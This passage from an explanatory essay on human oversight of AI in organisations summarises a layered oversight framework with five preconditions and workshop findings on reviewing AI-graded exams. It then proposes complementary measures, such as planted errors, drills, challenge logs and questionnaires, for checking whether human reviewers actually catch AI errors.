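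Questionnaires become less useful once managers have a stake in the score. Staff who fear reprisals may doubt that a survey is anonymous and give safe answers, so the worst units can look better than they are. A team's middling average can also hide a split, for example between senior staff who feel entirely free to speak and junior staff who don't.

### A framework for effective oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues, from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, tried to bring these strands together in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (March 2026). They define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By this standard, an override matters only if it helps to prevent harm.

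The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into layers. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual reports in real time. Developers look for patterns across many scans and may retrain the system. A compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties. People in each layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They can pass a problem they can't solve to another layer.

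Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task and list five preconditions for effective oversight:

1. Overseers have the relevant information in time.
2. They can detect it.
3. They interpret it correctly.
4. They are able to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness.
5. An intervention is available that would work in the situation.

These correspond fairly closely to noticing, judging and acting. The organisation's response appears mainly as communication between layers. Willingness, a focus of much of the research on silence and blame, is one part of the fourth precondition.

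The framework comes with a template in which an organisation writes down who monitors what, how often, and with what powers. Its creators tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template showed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. But the template doesn't specify how much time or skill is enough, and these trials didn't measure whether oversight improved. Gaube and colleagues themselves list the evaluation of oversight as an unsolved problem.

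Their definition of success is also hard to use directly. Serious harm is rare, and it may fall because the AI improved rather than because people oversaw it better. A hospital that relied on harm figures could take years to discover that its overseers were approving everything.

The design of an overseer's job can stop her from checking a system effectively, even when nobody discourages her from objecting. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded opinions but didn't measure how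 many grading errors each approach caught, which the researchers could have tested by planting known errors.

### Measures that work together

No single measure covers the whole chain from a wrong output to a correction, so an organisation needs several that fail in different ways.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts re-check all overrides and a random sample of accepted outputs | Whether overrides were right, and roughly how many errors get through | Rare errors, and any that also fool the experts |
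| Planted errors among correct outputs | Hit rate, false-alarm rate and threshold | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Drills in which a senior colleague supports a wrong output | Whether people object openly and whether anyone listens | Everyday behaviour, especially if staff recognise the drill |
| A log of challenges, replies and repairs | Whether the organisation answers and removes causes | Doubts that nobody voiced |
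| A short anonymous questionnaire | Who expects trouble for speaking up | Whether people act as they say they would |

Re-checking overrides is the easiest place to start. In the example of the two reviewers, an expert who re-checked each one's 20 overrides would find 18 justified for the careful reviewer and probably none or one for the random reviewer. Checking accepted outputs takes more work. A random sample of 100 would contain about two errors on average for the random reviewer and 0.2 for the careful one. But the random reviewer's sample would have roughly a one in eight chance of containing no errors, so a clean sample of that size can't distinguish the two reviewers with confidence.

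Differences between the measures can help locate a problem. If staff do well with planted errors but the log contains almost no challenges, they may be correcting outputs privately or keeping quiet. If questionnaire answers are positive but planted-error results are poor, the team is comfortable but isn't catching many errors. If the log contains many challenges but few repairs follow, that suggests the problem lies with the managers who receive the challenges.

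This set of measures is a suggestion drawn from separate lines of research, and it would need its own trial. A manager who chose the system, or whose bonus depends on processing cases quickly, has reasons to plant errors that are easy to spot and to classify awkward overrides as mistakes, so someone outside that manager's control should select the test cases and mark the answers.
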